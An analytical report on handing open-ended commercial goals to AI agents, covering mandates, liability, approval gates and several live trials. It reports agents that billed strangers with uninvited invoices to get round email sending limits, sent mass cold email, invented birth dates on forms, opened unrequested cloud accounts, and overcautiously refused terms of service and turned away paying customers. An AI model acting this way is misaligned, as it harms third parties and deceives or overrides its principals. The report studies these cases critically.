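# Delegating open-ended goals to AI agents that make deals online: authority, accountability and traceability

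## What it means to give an AI agent a goal and let it make deals

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account and a payment method. People and companies now use agents to buy, book, subscribe and negotiate. An agent may open an account with a supplier, negotiate a price by email and accept a contract with a click. The person who gave it the goal may learn about the contract only when the first charge appears.

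People have always run some risk of this kind when sending an employee or broker to do business for them, and the law has long had rules for it. But those rules are based on a human go-between, who can read a contract, worry about it and pay for a mistake.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it can write an itinerary but cannot book the flight. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish agents by their ability to change the state of the world and respond to the change. They describe an agent as a loop in which the software takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them, and takes in the result.

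Present-day agents work in a loop, roughly as follows. The model receives the goal and a list of available tools, with instructions for calling each one. It plans at least its next step and writes a tool call, such as a search for printers under $200. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call, perhaps to open a page, fill in a form or email a seller. This continues until the model reports that the work is done, the time or money runs out, or the software stops the agent to ask a human. Such a stop is called an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a human to accept or refuse a proposed action.

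In the loop, accepting a supplier's terms is a tool call, just like loading the next page of a catalogue, and it goes through as easily unless somebody has added an approval step. Mistakes also carry forward, because the model's own earlier text is part of what it reads. If it misreads a monthly price as a yearly one, its later comparisons may all start from the wrong number.

The idea of delegating errands to software is older than language models. A 1987 Apple video, *Knowledge Navigator*, showed people doing this with a software assistant, and in the 1990s researchers built "software agents", programs that could run without a user at the keyboard, react to their surroundings and pursue goals. Some of these, called "shopping bots", gathered prices from across the internet. They worked best for goods that are the same wherever one buys them, such as books and CDs. Early language models such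 as GPT-2 only produced text, but developers connected later models to browsers, email and payment systems. This widened the range of possible deals, because a model that can read any page and write any email can deal with a supplier whose terms exist only as prose. In September 2025 Google published a technical standard for payments by agents, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released one for purchases.

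### Instructions and goals

An open-ended goal, such as "cut the shop's running costs", specifies a result and leaves the means to the agent. The agent might cancel a subscription, change the electricity supplier, ask the landlord for a lower rent or promise a year of orders in return for a discount. It also chooses its counterparties and decides what terms to offer and accept. An instruction such as "buy this printer" leaves the agent little to decide, because the person giving it has already chosen the product and often the seller and price.

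The line between the two is not sharp. In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone told to send a document by overnight mail still has to choose a courier. They also cite a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. An unspoken rule such as "get the best price" seems adequate for buying eggs in normal times, but when bird flu makes them expensive, the agent also has to decide whether to buy them at all. A request to cut costs leaves nearly the whole task open. Computer scientists call this under-specification. Longer instructions help, but Riedl and Desai are surely right that nobody can list every acceptable and unacceptable act in a setting as varied as ordinary commerce.

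A goal can also outlast any particular request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. The agent can begin that search without the user having asked for a new contract that day. In another example, the agent notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. An agent in a single product can therefore start some actions on its own and wait for approval before taking others.

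### Products in use in late 2026

The assistants in those examples are Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. On personal accounts, Dots were at first open only to subscribers paying $100 a month or more. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that subscribers in the United States can approve those purchases through a payment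 feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

Muse, the rival product from Facebook's owner, Meta, already has many users. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), dated 8 September, presented it as a personal agent for everyone. About six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same call, says he put daily use at about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse, which would be about 2.5 million. These figures don't show how many people let Muse spend money, but at least some shop with it. Demand was high enough that Zuckerberg had Stripe raise credit limits, according to *Mark Zuckerberg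 says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Pion, a platform from Andon Labs, goes further by having AI agents run whole businesses. The company uses it for its own AI-run businesses, and in September 2026 it opened the platform to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list. The announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), describes handing a business over to persistent agents with access to email, phone, banking and a browser. Early results are poor, with all 15 AI-run businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* showing a loss.

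Andon gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and the task of opening a physical store, which became the company's own shop in San Francisco. But Andon's human founders signed the three-year lease on the premises.

### The people and companies involved

Every such arrangement has four roles. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent is the software. The provider is the company that supplies the AI model or the agent service. The third party is anyone outside the delegation with whom the agent deals, such as a supplier, a job applicant or a public office. Computer scientists have mostly considered only the agent and whoever sets its objective. Riedl and Desai see this neglect of the third party as a serious gap, because a seller has to know who the principal is before it can judge whether they will pay for an order.

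Real cases don't always fit this scheme neatly. In the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs is both the principal and the provider of the agent service, while another provider, Anthropic, supplies the underlying model, Claude. A human agent who oversteps can be sued, fined or in some cases imprisoned, but software can't, so someone in one of the other roles has to bear any loss.

The provider may have interests of its own in a deal. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer, because the company behind the agent has an arrangement with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. There is now a commercial reason to worry about this, because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov reported. Meta would earn something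 when a sale goes through and nothing when Muse advises against buying, though this is not evidence that Muse steers anyone towards sellers who pay.

### Why a deal differs from an answer

When an AI agent makes a deal, it creates duties, such as paying, delivering or giving notice before leaving, and these can fall on someone who has never read the deal. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a human still has to read it and act on it, and may notice the problem.

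Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, retells how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. If Instinct had only listed restaurants, the misunderstanding would have cost him nothing.

An agent's deals also affect the other party. A restaurant that takes a booking holds a table and perhaps turns other diners away, and it may not know that software made the reservation. Riedl and Desai point to bots that book tables to resell them. A restaurant might welcome an agent working for a regular customer and refuse a reseller's bot, but it cannot choose between them unless it can find out whom each represents.

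When such a deal goes wrong, people tend to ask whose fault it was. That runs together three questions which are better kept apart:

- Did the agent have authority to do what it did?
- Who is bound by the deal, or liable for the harm?
- Can anyone trace the act to a person or an organisation?

An agent's authority depends first on its mandate, which is the goal it is given and the limits on what it may do, spend and promise. Yeh's request to find a table did not, on any natural reading, include permission to book one. Sometimes parties other than the principal also have a say. In October 2026 large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let unvetted outside agents in, and White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Vogel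 grants that each side has a point and concludes that nobody has yet settled what authorization means when software acts.

The law sometimes binds a principal to a deal that the agent had no permission to make. Otherwise people could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and sellers would soon stop dealing with agents. Yeh was billed for the table whether or not he had authorised the booking, but this does not mean he legally owed the money.

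Even when it is clear whether an agent had authority to act, it may be impossible to trace the act. A reseller's bot may do exactly what its owner wants and still leave the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge for it. Tracing can also fail within a single company. EqualAI, the AI governance organisation that Vogel leads, took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an imaginary firm. They found audit trails too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done and vendor contracts that did not specify who was responsible for its errors. That was an exercise, and EqualAI has a governance roadmap to promote. But Vogel also cites the security firm Manifold's public record of real agent incidents, which lists 59 since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light.

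### An invented example: the packaging contract

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small shop gives an AI agent a budget of $10,000, a limit of $1,000 on any single payment, and the goal of cutting the shop's costs. She does not say which costs to cut, which suppliers to use or what sort of contract she would accept.

The agent signs a contract for packaging in her name. It runs for 36 months at $900 a month. She has not read it.

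Each payment is below her $1,000 limit. The first eleven total $9,900, and the twelfth takes her over her $10,000 budget. Her commitment, the total she may owe over the full length of the deal, is $32,400 before any fee for leaving early, more than three times her budget. She might say that she obviously meant to risk no more than $10,000, but someone reading her limits literally might answer that she capped what the agent could spend but not what it could commit her to. The supplier has a signed contract in the name of a real shop owner and may have no reason to suspect that she has never seen it.

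## What agents did when given money and a broad goal

The shop owner in that example can consult some evidence before she hands over her $10,000. Since 2025, a few organisations have given AI agents real money, working accounts and goals about as broad as hers, and have published the results. In the trials with the broadest goals, no agent has made a profit. In the short trials, each agent lost at most a few hundred dollars, which a small business could survive. The agents' behaviour towards other people is more worrying, because some billed strangers for work nobody had ordered, sent hundreds of unwanted emails or typed false birth dates into forms.

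### The office vending machine

The earliest of these trials, Project Vend, gave an AI agent a narrow job. Starting in mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small vending shop in a San Francisco office, according to IntuitionLabs. By August, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took customers' requests over Slack. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), they could also ask Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering or to restock the shelves, for a fee.

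Wall Street Journal reporters soon talked one vending agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The agent had prices and a goal, but customers could still persuade it to abandon both.

Newer models apparently did much better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that six months after installation the machine at Anthropic was doing so well it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. His company runs and promotes such agents, so his opinion is weaker evidence than a set of accounts would be. Fortune also describes the premise as a business with no human input, which is not quite accurate because staff restock the shelves for a fee.

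The evidence of progress is firmer in simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a test designed by Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a simulated year. It has to manage stock, prices and daily fees, and negotiate with suppliers, some of them hostile. The score is an average over five such years, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with a closing bank balance of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182, and GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth with $9,619.

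### Luna's shop

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. So the company gave Luna the shop in San Francisco. Luna had $100,000 to spend and orders to make a profit, according to Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages the shop through email, a phone line, its credit card and security cameras. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. It found painters on the review site Yelp, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

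Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. In one week these included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to an employee's schedule. When a tool broke or a strategic question came up, Luna asked "the Board". The post replied to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, but a model's own summary of its independence is a poor substitute for those logs.

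Andon Labs kept the heaviest obligations for itself. Its founders signed the lease, and the company formally employs every worker, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company says it did this because nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the trial offers little evidence about what happens when an agent takes on a lease or a payroll in its principal's name.

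In August 2026 the shop made the news because Luna had dismissed a worker. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* introduces it as the first time an AI fired a human, and reports that some advocates saw the start of an age of "robo-bosses". Stan's account, which draws on the conversation logs, is less dramatic. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further. People at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

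Petersson remarked that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. On these facts, Luna was forgetful rather than ruthless. It is also doubtful that Luna really made the decision, because an employer who asks whether a persistently late worker is still a good fit more or less suggests the answer.

The shop had made sales but no profit by the time of the dismissal. According to a Slashdot summary in September, a newspaper visited the shop and found no customers and a business losing money fast.

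### Seven agents told to make money

Luna had a lease, a street address and a company's backing. Bottleneck Labs, a research company, gave its agents much less structure and supervised them less closely.

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes a first trial that lasted 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working iPhone app called GutCheck, with $350, an email address and full control of a computer. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent improved some of the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors prevented it from buying ads through Apple and Meta.

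With time running out, the agent set up a $99.50 campaign on a service that supplies human testers. The campaign recruited 50 people to try the app and gave them an incentive to pay for it, so the business was in effect paying people to become its customers. The agent also repeatedly emailed the app's existing test users. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the app earned no new revenue.

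In one episode that went better, the agent wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. He agreed. When a security check blocked the agent from posting, it asked Roberts to post for it, and he agreed again.

The second trial was larger. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven agents, all on different models, each had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, an email address and a Stripe account for taking payments. They also had browsing tools that could get past the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Unlike in the first trial, the agents had no existing business to run. They had 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now".

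The agent on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service called CodeProbe, which sold reviews of software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It sent project owners a free report and offered a paid one. When it reached its email account's sending limit, it subscribed to a second email service and sent another 113 messages before that service blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and that those emails did not count towards its limits. So it sent 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, totalling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing.

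The agent's reasoning log makes this more troubling because it shows that the agent rightly questioned whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but then decided that billing people who had received a free report was "a legitimate sales action".

The agent on xAI's Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where people had posted that they were looking for work. One of these people complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When this agent hit its email limit, it also started sending invoices, worth $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents once it learned what they were doing, and voided every invoice.

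The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and made no money except $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, and their sites had 11 genuine visitors. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72-hour trial, and the Muse agent slept for more than 40 hours straight. The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100. Running the models cost another $2,800, or about $400 per agent, which is more than each had been given to invest.

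GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in this trial and again earned nothing, although it does well in the simulated vending business. The most likely explanation is that a vending machine in an office already has people walking past it, while a new website has no visitors until somebody finds them. These agents failed to find visitors, and they started to misbehave while trying.

### Fifteen businesses under stricter rules

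Andon Labs published a more controlled trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised five businesses, started them with $1,000 each, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had its own American bank account with a debit card and could take payments through Stripe. The agents could also browse the web, send email, host a website and start further agents. The rules banned cold outreach (unsolicited messages) and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

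| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses | Average spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 | $282 |

The sales and losses come from Andon Labs' published list of businesses. The revenue figures come from Faisal, whose averages agree with that list. The spending column is the sum of revenue and losses, which assumes that each loss is spending minus revenue. On that basis, Fable earned back about 41 cents of every dollar it spent, and Neon about 9 cents.

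All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent typically for a business run by people. Most of its revenue came from same-day funeral programmes and from reports that builders need for energy-code permits. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen businesses, so it must have spent about $840 of its $1,000.

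Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, which put Astra first although it had sold nothing. The company said Astra had calculated "that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, the model reached that conclusion more out of pessimism than from data. It was right about these 77 hours, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen, but an agent that does nothing is no use to the person paying for it.

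The models also behaved very differently when a website or a rule got in the way. These details come from Faisal's account. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. It interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Neon finished tasks that the other models passed to a human. It also promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice made up a birth date to complete a sign-up form. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

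Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, which is hard to reconcile with the tasks that models gave to people. If staff completed some of those tasks, the businesses were less independent than a ban on human help would imply.

Astra's refusal to accept terms of service is the result most relevant to the packaging contract. Accepting terms usually means entering an agreement on someone else's behalf, and an agent that refuses leaves that decision to a person. But it also can't open most of the accounts a business needs, so an owner who used Astra might avoid unread contracts but still have no working shop after three days.

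### Wording, ability and choice of model

The instructions may explain the worst behaviour. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as they could and mentioned no limits, and they sent thousands of emails. Andon Labs banned cold outreach, and every sale came from an advertisement that the customer had clicked on. But the two trials also used different models, with newer ones in the December trial, and neither company ran the same model with and without the ban.

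AI Village comes closer to that comparison. In this project, a non-profit called Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and a series of goals. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to "do random acts of kindness", and the agents began sending thank-you emails to strangers. Sage then told them to stop sending unsolicited email. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a reply in which Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the agents were "switching their approach completely". This was an organiser's impression on the first day, not a measurement. But the agents and their accounts were the same before and after, so the new instruction is the obvious explanation for the change.

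The purchase of testers also looks like a problem of wording, because "Grow this business" does not distinguish between people who want the app and people hired to install it. One would expect a human manager to know the difference, but an agent evidently may not act on it when it faces a deadline and four other routes are closed.

The wording of the prompt alone can't explain the invoices, though. All seven of Bottleneck's agents had the same prompt, but only Qwen and Grok billed strangers, for a total of $12,431. In the December trial, the models had the same rules and faced similar forms, but Neon invented birth dates and Fable refused to. The choice of model may therefore matter about as much as the phrasing of the goal.

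Weak ability caused other problems, mostly for the principal. Luna forgot its own attendance policy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to notice that the browser had used up its computer's memory, and it lost three of its 24 hours to the resulting crash. But weak ability also led to some of the breaches. In Bottleneck's first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol paid for testers only after ordinary marketing had failed. In the second, Qwen and Grok turned to invoices when they reached their email limits. Email services set such limits largely to prevent spam, but Qwen treated its limit as a delivery fault and looked for a way round it. These trials don't show whether a more capable agent would have had no need for the workaround or would have found a better one.

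Independence and misconduct may also go together, because the same readiness to get past an obstacle leads an agent to complete a form and to make up the information it requires. Neon and Astra fit that pattern. Fable fits it less well, because it made nearly all the sales but refused to lie about a birth date.

### How much weight the results can bear

These trials produced little data. Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once in its larger trial, so in a second run Qwen might have sent no invoices, while a model that had behaved well might have sent many. Testing five businesses per model is better, but one bad idea can still move the average, as the funeral programmes did for Fable. The December trial also took place during the holiday season, which probably helped a business called Santa Picked Up make its four sales.

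Headlines have overstated the significance of the lack of profit. Very few human founders would be in profit three days after thinking of a business. Luna's months of losses are stronger evidence of poor performance, although new shops often take longer than that to become profitable.

For the shop owner, the larger gap is that these results count cash but not future payments. A three-day trial ends before a monthly subscription first renews, and long before anyone asks to leave a contract early. An agent could have finished such a trial with $900 in the bank and three years of payments still to make. The results therefore offer her little guidance on her $32,400 commitment. They also understate the cost of the work. Andon Labs did not publish the cost of running the models in December, and in Bottleneck's trial that cost was almost eight times what the agents spent.

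The organisers have their own reasons for running and publicising trials. Andon Labs used Pion, the platform it is opening to outside customers, for the December trial. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that Luna's shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and admits that his own article helps with the marketing. Bottleneck Labs put $12,431 in its headline, though nobody paid any of it. These motives don't make the reported events untrue. Bottleneck also released its agents' full logs, so readers can check what the agents did, which they can't do with a leaderboard.

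Researchers can repeat simulations many times, but a model may detect that it is in one and behave differently. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Andon Labs now tries to combine simulations with tests in live businesses by using "digital clones", copies of a live business that continue as simulations.

### People who never agreed to take part

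Clones would also spare outsiders from unwanted messages, to which some have objected strongly. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was among the people who received a thank-you email from AI Village, whose agent had found his address in a software project's records. He replied furiously in public. The email did little damage, but Willison, a programmer and blogger, thinks Sage should not have let software contact strangers without human review. A month earlier, Sage had described how its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, and they were mostly harmless only because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

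Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager that sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) argues that such experiments "steal time from people" and that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

The organisers answer that they have to let agents act in the world to learn how they behave there. Binksmith wanted to see how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, which require contact with people. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says in The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) that the company wants to find out what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. This argument has some merit. Few people would have guessed that an agent short of email would start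 sending invoices, and it is better to learn this in a monitored trial than from a company that isn't watching its agent.

But this argument is a reason to give agents realistic tasks, and it doesn't show that every message has to reach a stranger. If a person had been required to approve Qwen's invoices, the researchers would have seen the same reasoning and the same attempt in the log, and no one would have received a bill. They would lose the outsiders' responses, which matter in a test of selling or negotiation, but they could recruit people who agree to take part. The December rules partly address the objection, since customers had at least clicked on an advertisement, but a person ordering funeral programmes has agreed to buy printing and not necessarily to join an experiment.

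In response to the criticism, Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed its instructions sooner, though he thought the emails had wasted little time. Willison came to see why Sage needed to give the agents an instruction. Sage could have shut their email accounts, but an agent with a browser and free use of a computer could have signed up for another one.

The time human review takes depends on what the human has to review. At one minute per item, a person would have needed nearly 47 hours to read Bottleneck's 2,797 emails, but only 50 minutes to read the 50 invoices from Qwen.

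## Writing the mandate: limits on what the agent may do, spend and promise

A principal who can review only some of what an agent does has to decide in advance what it may do alone. The shop owner's limits, a $10,000 budget and a $1,000 cap on any single payment, did not stop her agent from entering into the packaging contract.

### From a goal to a list of limits

A fuller mandate for her shop might look like this.

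| Part of the mandate | What the owner might write |
|---|---|
| Permitted kinds of deal | Packaging, cleaning, phone and software. No loans, leases or hiring of staff. |
| Permitted counterparties | Current suppliers and a list she has approved. Anyone else needs her consent. |
| Payment limit | $1,000 for any single payment |
| Limit on total commitment | $10,000 across all open deals, including fees for leaving early |
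| Maximum contract length | 12 months, with no automatic renewal |
| Forbidden statements | No promises of future orders, and no facts about her or the shop that she has not supplied |
| Hiring of other agents | Only with her consent, and out of the same $10,000 |
| Expiry date | 30 days from the start |
| In doubt | Accept nothing, save the offer and ask. No reply means no. |

The surest way to prevent an agent from making a certain kind of deal is to withhold the tool it would need. But an agent with a web browser can use almost any sign-up page, so it also needs a check on what it is about to accept.

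Software can limit the agent's counterparties by listing the websites it may visit. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026) describes agentdesktop, a free program that writes one central rule, such as a list of permitted web domains, into the settings of several coding agents. A domain list works less well for a marketplace, where one domain may host thousands of sellers. The list may also exclude the cheapest supplier, so the owner might let the agent propose new suppliers for her to approve.

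A bank or payment service can enforce a limit on each payment without the agent's help. But an agent can split a $1,200 bill into two payments of $600, so the mandate also needs a limit on the total.

Commitment is harder to check because the numbers are in the contract. Software has to add up one-off charges, every regular payment over the full term and any exit fee, then add the result to the total for deals already open. The running total matters because five one-year deals at $150 a month may each seem small but together commit her to $9,000.

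The limit on length rules out contracts that are cheap but long. At $20 a month, a ten-year contract commits her to only $2,400, but she may have closed the shop by then. Automatic renewal can turn a short contract into a long one, so the mandate has to cover renewals too.

Bans on certain statements are the hardest part of the mandate to enforce, because an agent can make a promise in many ways. A second model can check outgoing messages, but it may miss things too. Letting the agent draft messages but not send them is safer. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send email. She cites the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant sent an email without consulting her, though Stanton called the email innocuous.

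If the agent can hire other agents, a separate spending limit for each one does little to control the total, because ten agents with $1,000 each can spend $10,000. Sub-agents must therefore spend from the first agent's budget, and they should inherit its other limits.

An expiry date works only if the agent's access ends with it. Vogel mentions a tester who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account from the same assistant. In agentdesktop, access lapses after five minutes by default unless the software renews it, which seems sensible. Expiry doesn't end the deals the agent has already made, so the owner still needs a list of them.

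### The packaging contract under these limits

Each monthly payment of $900 is within the $1,000 limit, but the 36 payments total $32,400, which exceeds the $10,000 budget by $22,400. The contract is also three times the permitted length. Even a 12-month version would cost $10,800 and exceed the budget by $800. An 11-month version would cost $9,900 and leave only $100 for other deals.

The arithmetic is simple, but the software needs the right numbers. If the agent misreads 36 months as 3, the software calculates a commitment of $2,700 and lets the contract through. A request for approval should therefore show the owner the contract clause beside the agent's figure.

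A contract that exceeds the limit may still be a good one. If her present packaging costs $1,100 a month, the new supplier would save her $7,200 over three years. She might want that deal if she expects to need the boxes for that long. So when a contract would exceed the commitment limit, it makes sense for the agent to ask her rather than refuse it outright.

### Why no mandate covers every case

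Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing down remote possibilities takes more effort than it is worth, and some things that matter, such as whether a supplier is helpful, are difficult to prove to a court.

The economist Oliver Hart and his colleagues studied who gets to decide matters that a contract doesn't cover, a power they called residual control. An employer usually keeps much of this power and can tell an employee how to handle a problem neither of them expected. An AI agent holds it by default, because the agent acts before its owner finds out, but the last line of the owner's mandate returns it to her.

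OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument about the company's rules for its models. It compares them to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation. It adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. For example, the shop's agent may not know that the owner plans to move to smaller premises next spring and will have nowhere to store three years of boxes.

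A longer mandate helps up to a point, but each added rule can also block something the person delegating the goal would have wanted. For example, a ban on leases stops the agent from renting a card reader for $15 a month.

### Agents that did more than the task

When instructions don't cover something, agents sometimes do things nobody wanted. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. Smith reports that the agent fixed it but also signed him up for services he hadn't requested from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Posta wasn't sure what else it had done. Claude fixed a problem on the computer of the husband of Idit Levine, Solo.io's chief executive, but also changed other settings without telling him, and he didn't find out for days.

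These are anecdotes from a company that makes agentdesktop and plans to sell a product based on it. Smith doesn't report what the two users had told their agents, so the agents may not have broken any explicit instruction. But a request to repair a computer doesn't include opening an account with a cloud provider, and a limit on the kinds of deal the agent could make would have covered it.

Few companies seem to enforce such limits yet. Smith cites a survey in which 86 percent of 235 security leaders at large enterprises said they don't enforce access policies for AI identities. Manifold's record of 59 real incidents also suggests weak enforcement, since Vogel says a security control detected only 11 of them.

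### Rules, standards and approval gates

The owner can write a limit as a fixed rule, such as "no contract longer than 12 months". A rule is predictable, and software outside the model can enforce it with very little effort. But it covers only what it mentions, so this one would block an excellent 13-month contract and allow a terrible 12-month one.

A general standard, such as "agree only to terms that a careful shop owner would accept", covers cases the owner has not thought of. For example, it may rule out a supplier's right to use her customers' addresses for advertising, which a list of numerical limits would miss. But a standard depends on the model's judgement at the moment of signing, and leaves the agent room to justify a bad decision. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the Qwen agent considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive, then found reasons to send them.

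An approval gate lets the owner use knowledge the agent lacks, but it takes her time, and the work stops while she is away. Yuval Kohavi, Solo.io's chief architect, wanted to give a coding agent a task in the evening and find it finished in the morning, so the agent couldn't stop at midnight to ask a question. He also needed to know that it would do nothing destructive while he slept. Fixed rules suit this situation better because they continue to work when nobody is awake.

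For most small businesses, it is probably best to set rules for money and time, require approval for large or unusual deals, and use a standard for everything else. The standard should include an instruction to ask the owner, since an agent that recognises a strange clause may still not know what the owner wants.

### What a gate costs

Suppose a larger business's agent proposes 200 deals a month, including 20 with commitments above $2,000. If a person spends three minutes on each deal, reviewing all 200 takes ten hours, while reviewing only the 20 large ones takes one hour.

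At a wage of $40 an hour, the nine hours saved are worth $360, or $2 for each of the 180 deals that nobody reviews. Reviewing these small deals would therefore pay only if it prevented an average loss of more than $2 per deal. That is a small amount, and review would save some businesses more. The 180 deals could also add up to almost $360,000 if each were just below the threshold. A rule that a person must review large deals therefore also needs a limit on total commitments, so that small deals go to a person too once the total reaches that limit.

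Another reason not to review everything is that people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals, where studies have often found that doctors override most of their prescribing software's warnings about possible drug interactions, partly because so many are irrelevant. Owners may be more careful, since a bad contract costs them their own money, but it would be unwise to count on that.

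Fatigue could make reviewing every deal less effective than reviewing only the large ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of the 200 deals are bad and four of those five are large. An attentive reviewer who checks only the large deals and catches 90 percent of the bad ones would stop 3.6 on average. A tired reviewer who checks all 200 and catches half of the bad ones would stop 2.5 on average and take ten times as long.

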